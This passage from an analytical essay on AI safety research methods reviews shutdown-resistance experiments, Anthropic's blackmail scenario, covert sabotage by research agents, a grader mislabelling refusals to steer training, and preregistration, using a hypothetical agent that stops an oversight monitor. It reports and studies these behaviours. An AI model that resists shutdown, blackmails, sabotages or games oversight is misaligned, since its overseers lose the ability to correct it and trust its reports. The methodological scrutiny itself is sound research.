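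The successful wording gave shutdown priority. It also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Either change could explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%. Testing a version with only one of the changes would have shown how much of the effect came from resolving the conflict.

The test in which the model faced being wiped could detect only a strong preference for survival, because clear instructions had already brought compliance to 100% and a mild preference might not have visibly lowered it. A mild preference would be easier to detect under ambiguous instructions, where behaviour can move in either direction. Palisade had run a similar test, in which it told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. But Palisade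 thought the models had probably inferred that such a dramatic situation was fictional, so the rise is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

Gemini's chain of thought supports the view that models were confused about what the task was. An LLM grader, itself Gemini 2.5 Pro, found reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs without advance warning and 89% of those with it. The share rose because the warning was more effective at removing other causes of non-compliance. Non-compliant runs fell from about 930 to 160, while those with this reasoning fell from roughly 307 to 142.

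### Palisade's reply

Palisade had not claimed that the models wanted to survive. In an autumn 2025 update, reported in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, it said that ambiguity could not fully explain the behavior. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which may teach some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions carefully.

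DeepMind's last variant cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that a model will comply once its task is finished. When the task is unfinished and the instructions are clear, there should be no resistance if ambiguity was the cause, but some should remain if the cause was a strong habit of completing tasks.

Published figures differ on how much shutdown resistance remained under clearer instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade's full paper tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A user prompt telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and the instruction that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%. But Live Science reports that Grok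 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting, and Futurism gives o3's resistance as 23%.

The placement of the instruction may explain the discrepancy. Thorstad describes instructions in the user prompt, and Palisade had found in July that moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules, increased resistance. A writer could therefore cite a real figure to describe Grok 4 as either almost fully obedient or almost fully defiant under strict instructions. The full set of variants supports the narrower conclusion that Grok 4's response depended heavily on how Palisade gave the instruction.

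The remaining resistance is evidence that ambiguity does not fully explain the behavior, at least for Grok 4 and codex-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts the two had written themselves. They concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, and that this environment is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival.

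A reader of Palisade's post tested the task-completion explanation by telling models they would earn points for allowing the shutdown. He then added the line about never running again, and resistance did not rise much. This suggests that the models' behavior was directed more at succeeding at the apparent task than at continuing to exist. He also disclosed that he had revised the prompt while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini, and advised readers to treat the results for those two models with caution.

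### Why an obedient model might still worry people

Some critics thought the re-analysis had explained away their main concern, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish a maths quiz is taking such a step, even if survival is not a lasting goal for it. An explicit instruction can block one such step, but nobody can list them all in advance.

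Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that a goal set by the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries between contexts. If developers can reliably state in plain language that human control comes first, they can prevent the worst outcomes. The disagreement is therefore about whether such general instructions work, and experiments on shutdown alone cannot settle it. A better test would give a model one general rule about obeying its user's intent, then count violations across many situations the rule does not mention.

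Public accounts largely dropped these distinctions. Live Science ran a headline saying that models might be developing a "survival drive", the explanation that Palisade Research itself considered weak. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025) records that a member of Congress cited the work in a hearing as a case of AI furthering its own goals over those of its programmers. The experiments show models acting against instructions, but "its own goals" is an explanation of that behaviour, and the goal in question was to solve maths problems that the researchers had assigned.

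Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the results give little support to the claim that people could not shut down an AI about to cause a catastrophe. He notes that the experiment used a single task involving no serious harm, that most of the resistance came from one model, and that clearer instructions reduced it. His point about the single task is somewhat weaker now, because in February 2026 Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance by a model controlling a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

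In April, Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which seven newer models acted to prevent the shutdown of another model. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The evidence for the behaviour is stronger than the evidence for either motive. As with Palisade's work, testing the two explanations would require variants of the experiment that remove one element at a time.

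### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's original description of its best-known demonstration. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the plan. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers and reported that the problem was not limited to its own models.

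Anthropic found the blackmail scenario by deliberately searching for situations in which safety training fails, and it disclosed that the set-up was artificial. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that, according to the supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Readers can tell from these disclosures that a high rate of blackmail in the scenario does not predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. To judge how unusual the scenario is, they would also need to know how many other versions the researchers tried and what happened in them.

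Later experiments show how much the results depended on the wording of the prompt. In one cited by *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues removed a line telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. But 18% is far from zero for a model whose developer trained it not to do such things, and a company could easily put a similar line in a real agent's instructions.

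Anthropic also tested whether a conflict between goals explained the blackmail, as a conflict between instructions had explained shutdown resistance in the maths experiment. It removed the explicit goal and told the models that their replacement shared their goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, whereas removing the conflict had ended shutdown resistance completely. Conflict therefore explains the shutdown resistance much better than the blackmail. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

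One critic rewrote this version to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier and made the characters more professional. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, although it tried to undermine the change in about half. When the critic deleted the line about pursuing goals from one variant, none of the ten runs showed signs of self-preservation. That result is still consistent with a true rate as high as 26%, and deleting the line from the original scenario did not eliminate blackmail. The line and the rest of the story seem to reinforce each other, so researchers who change only one of them can misjudge the importance of both.

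### What the authors and critics disagree about

The blogger Nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work", according to Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. His main complaint was that the scenario was too strange for anyone to say which real situation it represented, or whether the model's conduct would be wrong there. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied in detail. The defence of the work is that developers train models not to blackmail anyone, even in odd or fictional-looking circumstances, so one clear case shows that the training has failed.

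Both sides can be right because they are discussing different claims. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model never blackmails people, however long it took to find, but it does not show that blackmail is a likely danger in the workplace. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests on the same grounds, and proposes measuring how long it takes people to elicit a behaviour. The discarded prompts would then be evidence of how hard the behaviour is to elicit. A failure that takes a skilled team a month to produce is less worrying for everyday use than one that an amateur produces in ten minutes.

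Percentages for several models can mislead when they come from a demonstration built to show only that a behavior can occur. If the researchers developed the scenario mainly on one model, its details may suit that model's weaknesses, and another model may score low only because nobody looked for its weaknesses. Outsiders can investigate this by altering the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agentic Misalignment* provides a version for the institute's public testing software.

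### The 2026 follow-up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current Claude models. A scenario also becomes a poor test once it is famous, because developers know exactly what to fix. New scenarios are more informative, and Lynch, who also led the 2025 study, and his colleagues found several in which newer models from various developers misbehaved.

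This time Lynch and colleagues describe their search in much more detail. They imagined situations, ran them as simulations, read the transcripts and presented the most compelling. They name the models they used while refining particular scenarios and warn that a low rate in another model may only reflect where they looked. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 took covert action in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs combined.

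With 20 runs, Gemini's true failure rate in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no failures could have a true rate of up to 16%. The search for a scenario is unlikely to explain the whole difference between models, because Lynch and colleagues refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment covertly.

Another of their studies shows how to follow up a chance discovery by testing its cause. While reading transcripts, they noticed that a Claude model acting as a grader had mislabelled runs in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They then gave graders a fixed set of 18 such transcripts and changed only the stated consequence of the label. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that the correct label would train future models not to refuse, and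 in 16.7% when the stated consequence was reversed.

Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models treat as important, so the 85.6% is not a general error rate and the comparison with other developers' models is unfair. But the transcripts were identical in both conditions, so this choice cannot explain the drop to 16.7%, which can still support a causal claim about these cases.

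### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and that much of Nim's signing consisted of repeated demands for food.

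The paper criticizes the AI research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having weak theory, and describing models in language that implies beliefs and desires. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

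The paper's example of a loose measure comes from a study of models that cheat at chess. The study counted an unexpected move as a hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though the move might simply be bad. This definition matters little for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but it could change the conclusion for DeepSeek R1, which tried to do so in 8%.

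Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing a threatening story with a harmless one that has the same structure. For example, nobody would call a model a threat to humanity for wavering between two desserts after receiving conflicting advice. In Palisade's experiment, the notice could say that the next request would close the quiz instead of shutting down the computer. If models disabled the script just as often, the finding would show a tendency to avoid interruptions rather than shutdown in particular.

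A researcher involved in several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed that controls are essential for claims about what models tend to do. He thought they mattered less for showing what a model is capable of, and least for red-teaming, which tries to break a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere. This is a good defence of the blackmail study if it claims only that models can resort to blackmail. It does not cover claims about why they did so, which need controls in red-teaming as much as anywhere else.

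Summerfield and colleagues criticise the language of belief and desire by comparing a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray a friend on stage reveals nothing about the actor's own character. One researcher rejected this criticism, replying that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so its apparent beliefs and desires are worth describing. Another added that deception cannot be defined without reference to what the deceiver believes. These replies justify the vocabulary, but researchers who use it still have to show that the belief they attribute to a model predicts its behaviour better than a simpler explanation, such as that it was following instructions.

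*Lessons from a Chimp* also argues mostly from examples. It supports its claims about "many" studies with selected papers rather than a systematic count, so it provides stronger evidence that these weaknesses exist than of how common they are. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that the criticisms do not apply to every paper and that some researchers already use controls. Palisade Research has since accepted much of the argument. In its December 2025 appeal for funds, it wrote that current behavioural research "mostly produces existence proofs" and announced plans to vary prompts and environments systematically.

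### Whether model forensics can be neutral

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a discipline, "model forensics", for establishing why a model did something alarming. It describes this as a neutral investigation that may exonerate a model or build a case against it. It also describes "incriminating true positive cases" as a particularly important use, because companies may resist expensive safety measures without strong evidence.

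These aims are compatible if investigators investigate before they advocate. A case is a true positive only if the model is misaligned, and investigators do not know that when they start. If they choose tests to persuade a reluctant company, they are already assuming that the model is misaligned. The risk of doing this is greatest when they decide which results to count.

Suppose investigators predict that a misaligned model would hide its tracks, and it does not. The post recommends changing one's mind very little unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked, because the test may have been badly designed. A confirmed prediction, however, can be substantial evidence.

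A positive result on the made-up measure of bad intent triples the odds of misalignment, and a negative one halves them. Ten independent tests like this on a harmless model, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, will produce two positives on average. Investigators who count only those two positives will multiply the odds of misalignment by nine, while those who count all ten results will divide them by about 28.

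The advice is sound for a different kind of test, such as one that gives a positive result 10% of the time for a misaligned model and 1% of the time for a harmless one. A positive result then multiplies the odds of misalignment by ten, while a negative multiplies them by only 0.91. Investigators can therefore give a positive more weight than a negative, provided they estimate the test's sensitivity before seeing the result, for example by trying the test on a model known to be misaligned. If they judge the test insensitive only after a negative result, they can explain away any evidence that the model is harmless.

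The post's own case study does not show a bias towards finding misalignment. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told to make a small change to some code, it bypassed a check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors that blocked the change. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect of a lazy model. It showed no tendency to conceal the bypass by choosing a narrower review of its work. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that they could easily be wrong.

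If anything, the post's list of ten alarming behaviours with benign explanations is skewed towards benign explanations. The post acknowledges that the list is meant to persuade readers that such explanations are common, so it can't show how often alarming behaviours have them. Its entry on shutdown says that the behaviour disappears when the instructions are clear, which is true of DeepMind's experiments but omits the resistance that remained under Palisade's clarified prompts. Its entry on blackmail cites the fall in the blackmail rate to 18% as a sign that the prompt was responsible, but does not discuss the blackmail that remained.

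The post also suggests an exercise to measure bias in both directions. Researchers would create two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake, and investigators would have to write a report that incriminates only the first. Repeating this with many pairs would show how often a method incriminates a harmless model and how often it catches a misaligned one. A company asked to pay for expensive safeguards would have good reason to want both rates.

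## Preregistration and an experiment run in 2,430 versions

Deleting one line from Anthropic's blackmail scenario made Claude Opus 4.1 resort to blackmail far less often. An experiment on a language model involves dozens of choices like whether to include that line. To show how much these choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested one simple question with 2,430 versions of the same experiment.

The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number one has just seen. People first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 kilometres usually give higher estimates of its length than people first asked about 1,000 kilometres. Psychologists have replicated this effect many times, so Vaccaro had a range of human results to compare the models with.

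### From strong anchoring to its reverse

Vaccaro ran every combination of six choices.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt | A human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low | 3 |
| Delivery of the anchor | As a comparison, embedded in the question, or incidental | 3 |
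| Question | Five things to estimate | 5 |
| Outliers | Keep them or drop them | 2 |

For each combination she computed an anchoring index, following the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman. Their original index is

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the median estimate for the river is 2,200 kilometres after the high anchor and 1,400 after the low one, the index is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people who repeated the anchor would score 1. A negative index means estimates moved away from the anchor. Human results are typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

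Vaccaro's results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could conclude that models anchor much as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse, depending on which versions the researcher reported. Vaccaro takes no position on which conclusion is true and calls the exercise illustrative.

Some of this spread may come from real differences in how much models anchor, rather than from arbitrary choices. Only the rule for outliers is a choice about analysis, so the 2,430 versions are 1,215 experiments, each analysed in two ways. The other five choices change which model answered or what it was asked. But a paper's claim that "language models" anchor would depend on all six choices, and its readers would normally see the result of only one combination.

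### A robustness check chosen afterwards

Vaccaro shows that repeating a result on several models, which researchers often do to reassure readers, can mislead. She notes that someone could use her data to write that "across three models from different families and architectures, we find consistent evidence" of human-like anchoring. That statement would be true, but most of the other results would contradict it.

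A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Vaccaro's choices allow 270 combinations of settings, not counting the choice of model. Suppose each family contains three models, and each model independently gives a human-like index in 20% of the combinations. A researcher who names one model per family and one combination in advance will see all three models agree 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). If he picks the models after seeing the results, he needs only one success in each family, which raises the chance to about 12%. He could then write his sentence about any of roughly 31 of the 270 combinations. Real models tend to react alike to the same settings, which would narrow the gap between 0.8% and 12% but not close it unless they reacted identically.

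The remedy is to list the models beforehand and report the result for each one. Three successes out of three are much better evidence than three out of six with the failures left out.

### Building and reading a specification curve

A researcher can also report the results of every reasonable version of an analysis. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) introduced a method for doing this. The researcher lists every version that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not a duplicate, then runs them all. She plots the results, usually from lowest to highest, above a grid that shows which options produced each one. Finally, she tests whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

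A reader can first check where the curve crosses zero and how many points lie on either side. The grid then shows which choices affect the results. If nearly all the high results come from one way of delivering the anchor, the finding largely depends on that choice. If the marks for keeping and dropping outliers are scattered evenly along the curve, the outlier rule has little effect.

Counting significant results is not enough for the last step. Even if anchors did nothing, about 120 of 2,430 tests would be significant at the 5% level, and versions that share data can all show the same chance result. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide with a worked example, lists three test statistics that Simonsohn and his colleagues proposed for this step, including the median effect across all versions and the share of versions significant in the predicted direction. To see what chance would produce,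 the analyst can shuffle the labels that mark which replies followed a high anchor, recompute the whole curve, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled curves rarely match the real one on these statistics, chance is a poor explanation.

Simonsohn and his colleagues tried the method on three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other about giving hurricanes female or male names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

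The method moves some of the flexibility into the first step, because somebody has to decide which versions are defensible. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask when two options are interchangeable and when one is better justified. If there are good reasons to expect an incidental anchor to have little effect, including it among the versions will lower the median effect and make real anchoring look fragile. An analyst who wants the result to look robust can instead add near-copies of the version that shows the effect.

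Even a small curve could be useful in an incident report. For example, Anthropic could have plotted its two measures of Mythos 5's awareness side by side for every restart point and every edit, so that readers could see at once how much the measures differed.

### Cheap to rerun and easy to vary

Vaccaro argues that AI experiments are vulnerable to forking paths when another run is cheap and many design choices are defensible. Psychologists have many choices, but recruiting and paying new participants limits how many they can try. Engineers who score a model on a standard benchmark can rerun it cheaply, but the questions and the metric are fixed. Researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents can rerun them cheaply and also have many choices to make. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether to retry a failed reply, whether the agent keeps its memory between trials and how many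 tokens it may use. If the agent can use more tokens in one condition, the extra tokens may produce the difference that the researcher attributes to the condition. Readers can detect few of these choices, since a paper about one model need not mention the others that were tried.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues, by contrast, could not see what preregistration would achieve when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cost used to discourage people from trying versions of an experiment until one worked, and that something else must now discourage them. She points out that researchers now routinely preregister reviews of existing medical studies, even though anyone can redo one at almost no cost, because the results depend so heavily on which studies they include.

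Rerunning the published code checks only the published path, and few reviewers will pay to explore the rest, so sharing code is not enough, although some say it is. Vaccaro is right that the original team should bear that burden, because it already knows what it tried. But low cost also helps honest researchers, who can afford to run the whole curve and to repeat a surprising result on fresh data.

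### What the plan has to fix

Preregistration means making a dated, public record of hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences and journals do not require it. Vaccaro wrote a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents, and a hypothetical red-team test shows how it works.

A team has noticed that a coding agent sometimes stops a monitoring script that slows down its job. The agent may be avoiding oversight, or it may just be trying to speed up the job. To help distinguish these explanations, the team plans to run the same job 200 times with notes that call the script an oversight monitor, and 200 times with notes that call the same script a disk-usage check.

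| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent stops the script more often when the notes call it an oversight monitor |
| Model | example-agent-2026-11-03, through the developer's API, December 7 to 9 |
| Prompts | Full text attached, including the system prompt; the two sets of notes differ in one sentence |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; seeds 1 to 200 in each condition; at most 60 actions per run; no retries |
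| Primary outcome | Whether the agent stopped the script, according to the computer's process log |
| Grader | For a secondary outcome only, whether the closing report mentions stopping the script; exact grader version and prompt attached; unclear verdicts go to a person who cannot see the notes |
| Exclusions and refusals | A refusal counts as not stopping the script; no other runs are dropped |
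| Decision rule | The data support the hypothesis if the rate is at least ten percentage points higher with the oversight notes |
| Pilot history | 14 versions of the prompt, two models; the agent first stopped the script under version 9; pilot runs do not count |
| Exploratory | Anything about the agent's chain of thought |

The model field needs an exact version because a developer may change a model's behaviour while keeping its name. For a model that anyone can download, Vaccaro asks for the exact checkpoint (the model's saved state) and any compression applied to it. She wants prompts word for word because small changes in wording or formatting can change what a model does. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a seed fixes the random draw. Without these entries, a team could rerun a disappointing condition at another temperature and think of it as fixing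 a technical problem.

The entry on refusals can decide the outcome. Suppose the agent stops the script in 50 of 200 runs under each set of notes, but refuses the job in 80 of the oversight runs and 10 of the others. Counting refusals as runs in which the agent didn't stop the script gives a stop rate of 25% in both conditions. Dropping them gives 42% in the oversight runs and 26% in the others, which satisfies the decision rule. Either treatment sounds reasonable, and after seeing the data the team would know which one supports its suspicion.

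The decision rule also makes the team work out what its test can detect. If the notes make no difference, chance will produce a gap of at least ten points in the predicted direction less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rates are 35% and 20%, about 87% of experiments would satisfy the rule. But if the true gap is ten points, only about half would, so missing the threshold would not prove that the notes have no effect.

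In Vaccaro's template, researchers also confirm that they have not started collecting data, say where they will share the raw outputs, and list any other models or prompts they will use to check robustness. Later stages can depend on earlier results if the rule is in the plan. For example, a team can commit to switching to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

### The history of pilot runs

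A team can cheat by trying variations until one works and then registering only that one. It can also do this without meaning to cheat, because refining a prompt is a normal part of designing an experiment. Vaccaro addresses this with a pilot history, which records how many prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A dishonest team can falsify the history, but must then keep it consistent with any logs and code it shares.

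This field probably matters more for AI than for psychology. A psychologist who finds a fluke in a pilot and registers a new study will usually see it disappear. If a language model gives an anchoring index of 0.5 under one unusual combination of settings, it may well give about the same index under those settings next week. The registered study would then confirm a real result about one combination out of 2,430, which readers could easily mistake for a result about language models in general. In the red-team example, the registered runs can show whether the notes matter under version 14 of the prompt. Readers learn from the pilot history that the agent left the script alone under the first eight versions.

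Registering a single combination is arbitrary, as Vaccaro concedes. A team making a broad claim can instead register a set of prompts and models, along with the rule for aggregating the results. This combines preregistration with the specification curve and removes much of the team's freedom to decide afterwards which versions were defensible.

### Results with and without registration

Evidence on whether preregistration works comes from other fields, and most of it compares how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results.

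| Field and type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, public registry | 8% (2 of 25 trials) | 57% (17 of 30 trials) |
| Psychology, journal accepts the plan before the results | 44% (71 papers) | 96% (152 papers) |
| Psychology, ordinary preregistration | 69% (193 studies) | 68% (193 studies) |
| Parapsychology, registry that reviews plans | 16% (16 of 100 hypotheses) | 47% (95 of 204 hypotheses) |

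The heart trials come from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and compared those published before 2000 with later ones. None of the 55 came out between 1997 and 1999, so a cutoff at any of those years would have produced the same two groups. None of the earlier trials had declared its outcomes in the public registry before publication, and all the later ones had.

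For the same reason, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. Trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. Better routine care might, because it leaves a new drug less to improve, and so might the institute's greater involvement in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause.

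Their most useful figure is that 12 of the 25 registered trials in the later group found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half could have announced a success, which is close to the earlier rate of 57%. This comparison does not depend on what else changed in 2000, although nobody knows how many of the 12 teams would have switched outcomes.

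For a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 standard papers. Of the registered reports, 44% reported support for that hypothesis, compared with 96% of the standard papers. Registered reports restrict the analysis and also stop journals from rejecting a study because it found nothing, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes to the gap.

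van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, removed the second factor by leaving out registered reports. They matched 193 ordinary preregistered studies with unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year, and the difference in positive results vanished. Effect sizes did not differ significantly either. Vaccaro cites this study among evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but it found no clear sign of either. What it did find was larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116.

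Van den Akker and colleagues may have missed a difference because they counted results differently in registered and unregistered studies. For registered studies, they counted results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. Unregistered studies had no plan, so the team counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones that are less likely to be positive. Estimates of the share of positive results in the unregistered literature range from about two-thirds to 96% across these studies, partly because the teams used different rules for what to count.

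Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, suggest that the effectiveness of preregistration depends on scrutiny of the plan. They examined a registry for research on psychic abilities whose administrators review each confirmatory plan, ask for changes to almost all of them and never let researchers hide a study once testing starts. Parapsychology is a good place to look for false positives, because the effects it studies probably do not exist. The share of hypotheses supported in the registered studies was about a third of the share in unregistered studies from the same journals.

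Even 16% is about three times the rate expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so registration had not removed every problem. Wiseman and Watt mention leaks of information to participants and poor randomisation as possible causes. Watt co-founded the registry, and only 38 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted results. Their explanation fits the table, in which only the ordinary, unreviewed registrations made no difference. But the rows cover different fields and use different measures, and researchers chose whether to register. A fair test would randomly assign some AI teams to have their plans reviewed and others to file them without review.

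### Vague plans and broken plans

A plan restricts researchers only if it is precise and they follow it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared plans with published articles in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal that awarded badges for preregistration. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not clearly identify the plan or it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data.

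Many of these deviations were small, and some came from reviewers' suggestions. Claesen and colleagues stress that a deviation is not evidence of bias, since following a faulty plan would be worse. They gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a team whose plan specified very little was unlikely to be recorded as deviating from it. The sample covers 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to psychology, and practice may have improved since.

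Detailed forms help make preregistrations less vague. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) scored 53 plans written on a form with 26 questions and 53 written on a form with little guidance. The scores measured how well each plan closed 29 common degrees of freedom. To score high on outliers, for example, a plan had to include an exact definition of an outlier and how it would be handled. Plans written on the detailed form scored higher, but neither form closed every gap. When two coders independently counted the hypotheses in a plan, they agreed only 14% of the time. The detailed plans had also been checked for completeness, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

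These results support using Vaccaro's template rather than a free-form statement of intent, and they suggest that someone should check the final paper against the plan. In the red-team example, a reader could do this in minutes because the primary outcome is a line in a process log.

### A precise plan for a bad test

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model. If that link is weak, choosing the analysis in advance does little good, and they see no reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to a better theory.

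The shutdown experiments illustrate their point. A team could register the rate at which a model disables a shutdown script as its measure of a wish to survive, follow the plan, and still learn nothing about that wish, because a model trying only to finish its maths problems would disable the script too. The team would need a variant of the experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. Registering the plan would not give them that idea, although a reviewer might suggest it.

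Defenders largely accept this. *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a reply to the critics, agrees that preregistered work can be worthless and unregistered work excellent. The remaining case for preregistration is that a public plan makes a bad test easier for readers to recognise. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that the plan lets them judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to count against the claim if the claim was false. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) defends this argument.

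Rubin (2025) doubts the usual distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis, noting that neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on a formal definition. A preregistered plan can be useful without that definition, since its date shows which choices came before the data. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer and colleagues (2021) warn that rigid adherence to a plan can lock researchers into an invalid analysis. The best response is to change the analysis openly and report both versions. Van den Akker and colleagues did this after realising that their registered comparison treated the two groups unfairly, and the result was practically the same either way.

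### Room for surprises

Preregistration might also discourage exploration. Much of what researchers know about alarming model behaviour began with someone reading transcripts and noticing something odd, and a rule that only planned findings count would have excluded those discoveries. Vaccaro's template allows unplanned findings, with instructions to label them as exploratory and to register a follow-up for any that matter.

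*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as equally novel and creative, and more rigorous. Those ratings don't account for ideas that people dropped because registering them seemed too much trouble. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 355 researchers and found that most expected or experienced better projects from preregistration, but also more work.

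How much work it takes to preregister an incident investigation depends on when the team writes the plan. On the first day, nobody knows which questions matter, so a detailed plan would mostly be guesswork. Once the team has a hypothesis and is about to resample the model or open a new batch of transcripts, it has to write the prompts and choose a grader anyway. Lynch and colleagues reached that point after they noticed graders mislabelling refusals. They already had 18 transcripts and a single change to test, so preregistering would have taken perhaps an hour.

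## A safety study with frozen analysis rules

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a safety study much as a medical researcher would run a drug trial, and then had to change a good deal of his plan. Both the plan and the changes are useful to incident investigators. Before collecting his main data, he froze his rules for what to include, how to code and grade it, and what result would count for or against a hypothesis. He also registered these rules, though a team can freeze its rules without publishing them.

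### What the plan fixed

Developers usually measure the safety of a model on its own, but customers often use the model inside a scaffold, which is software that wraps it and organises its work. Gringras tested whether safety scores still hold inside a scaffold, using the February 2026 versions of six models and 2,617 items from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses the right requests. The fourth benchmark tests sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed.

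Each model answered every item directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model can reason and call simple tools before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

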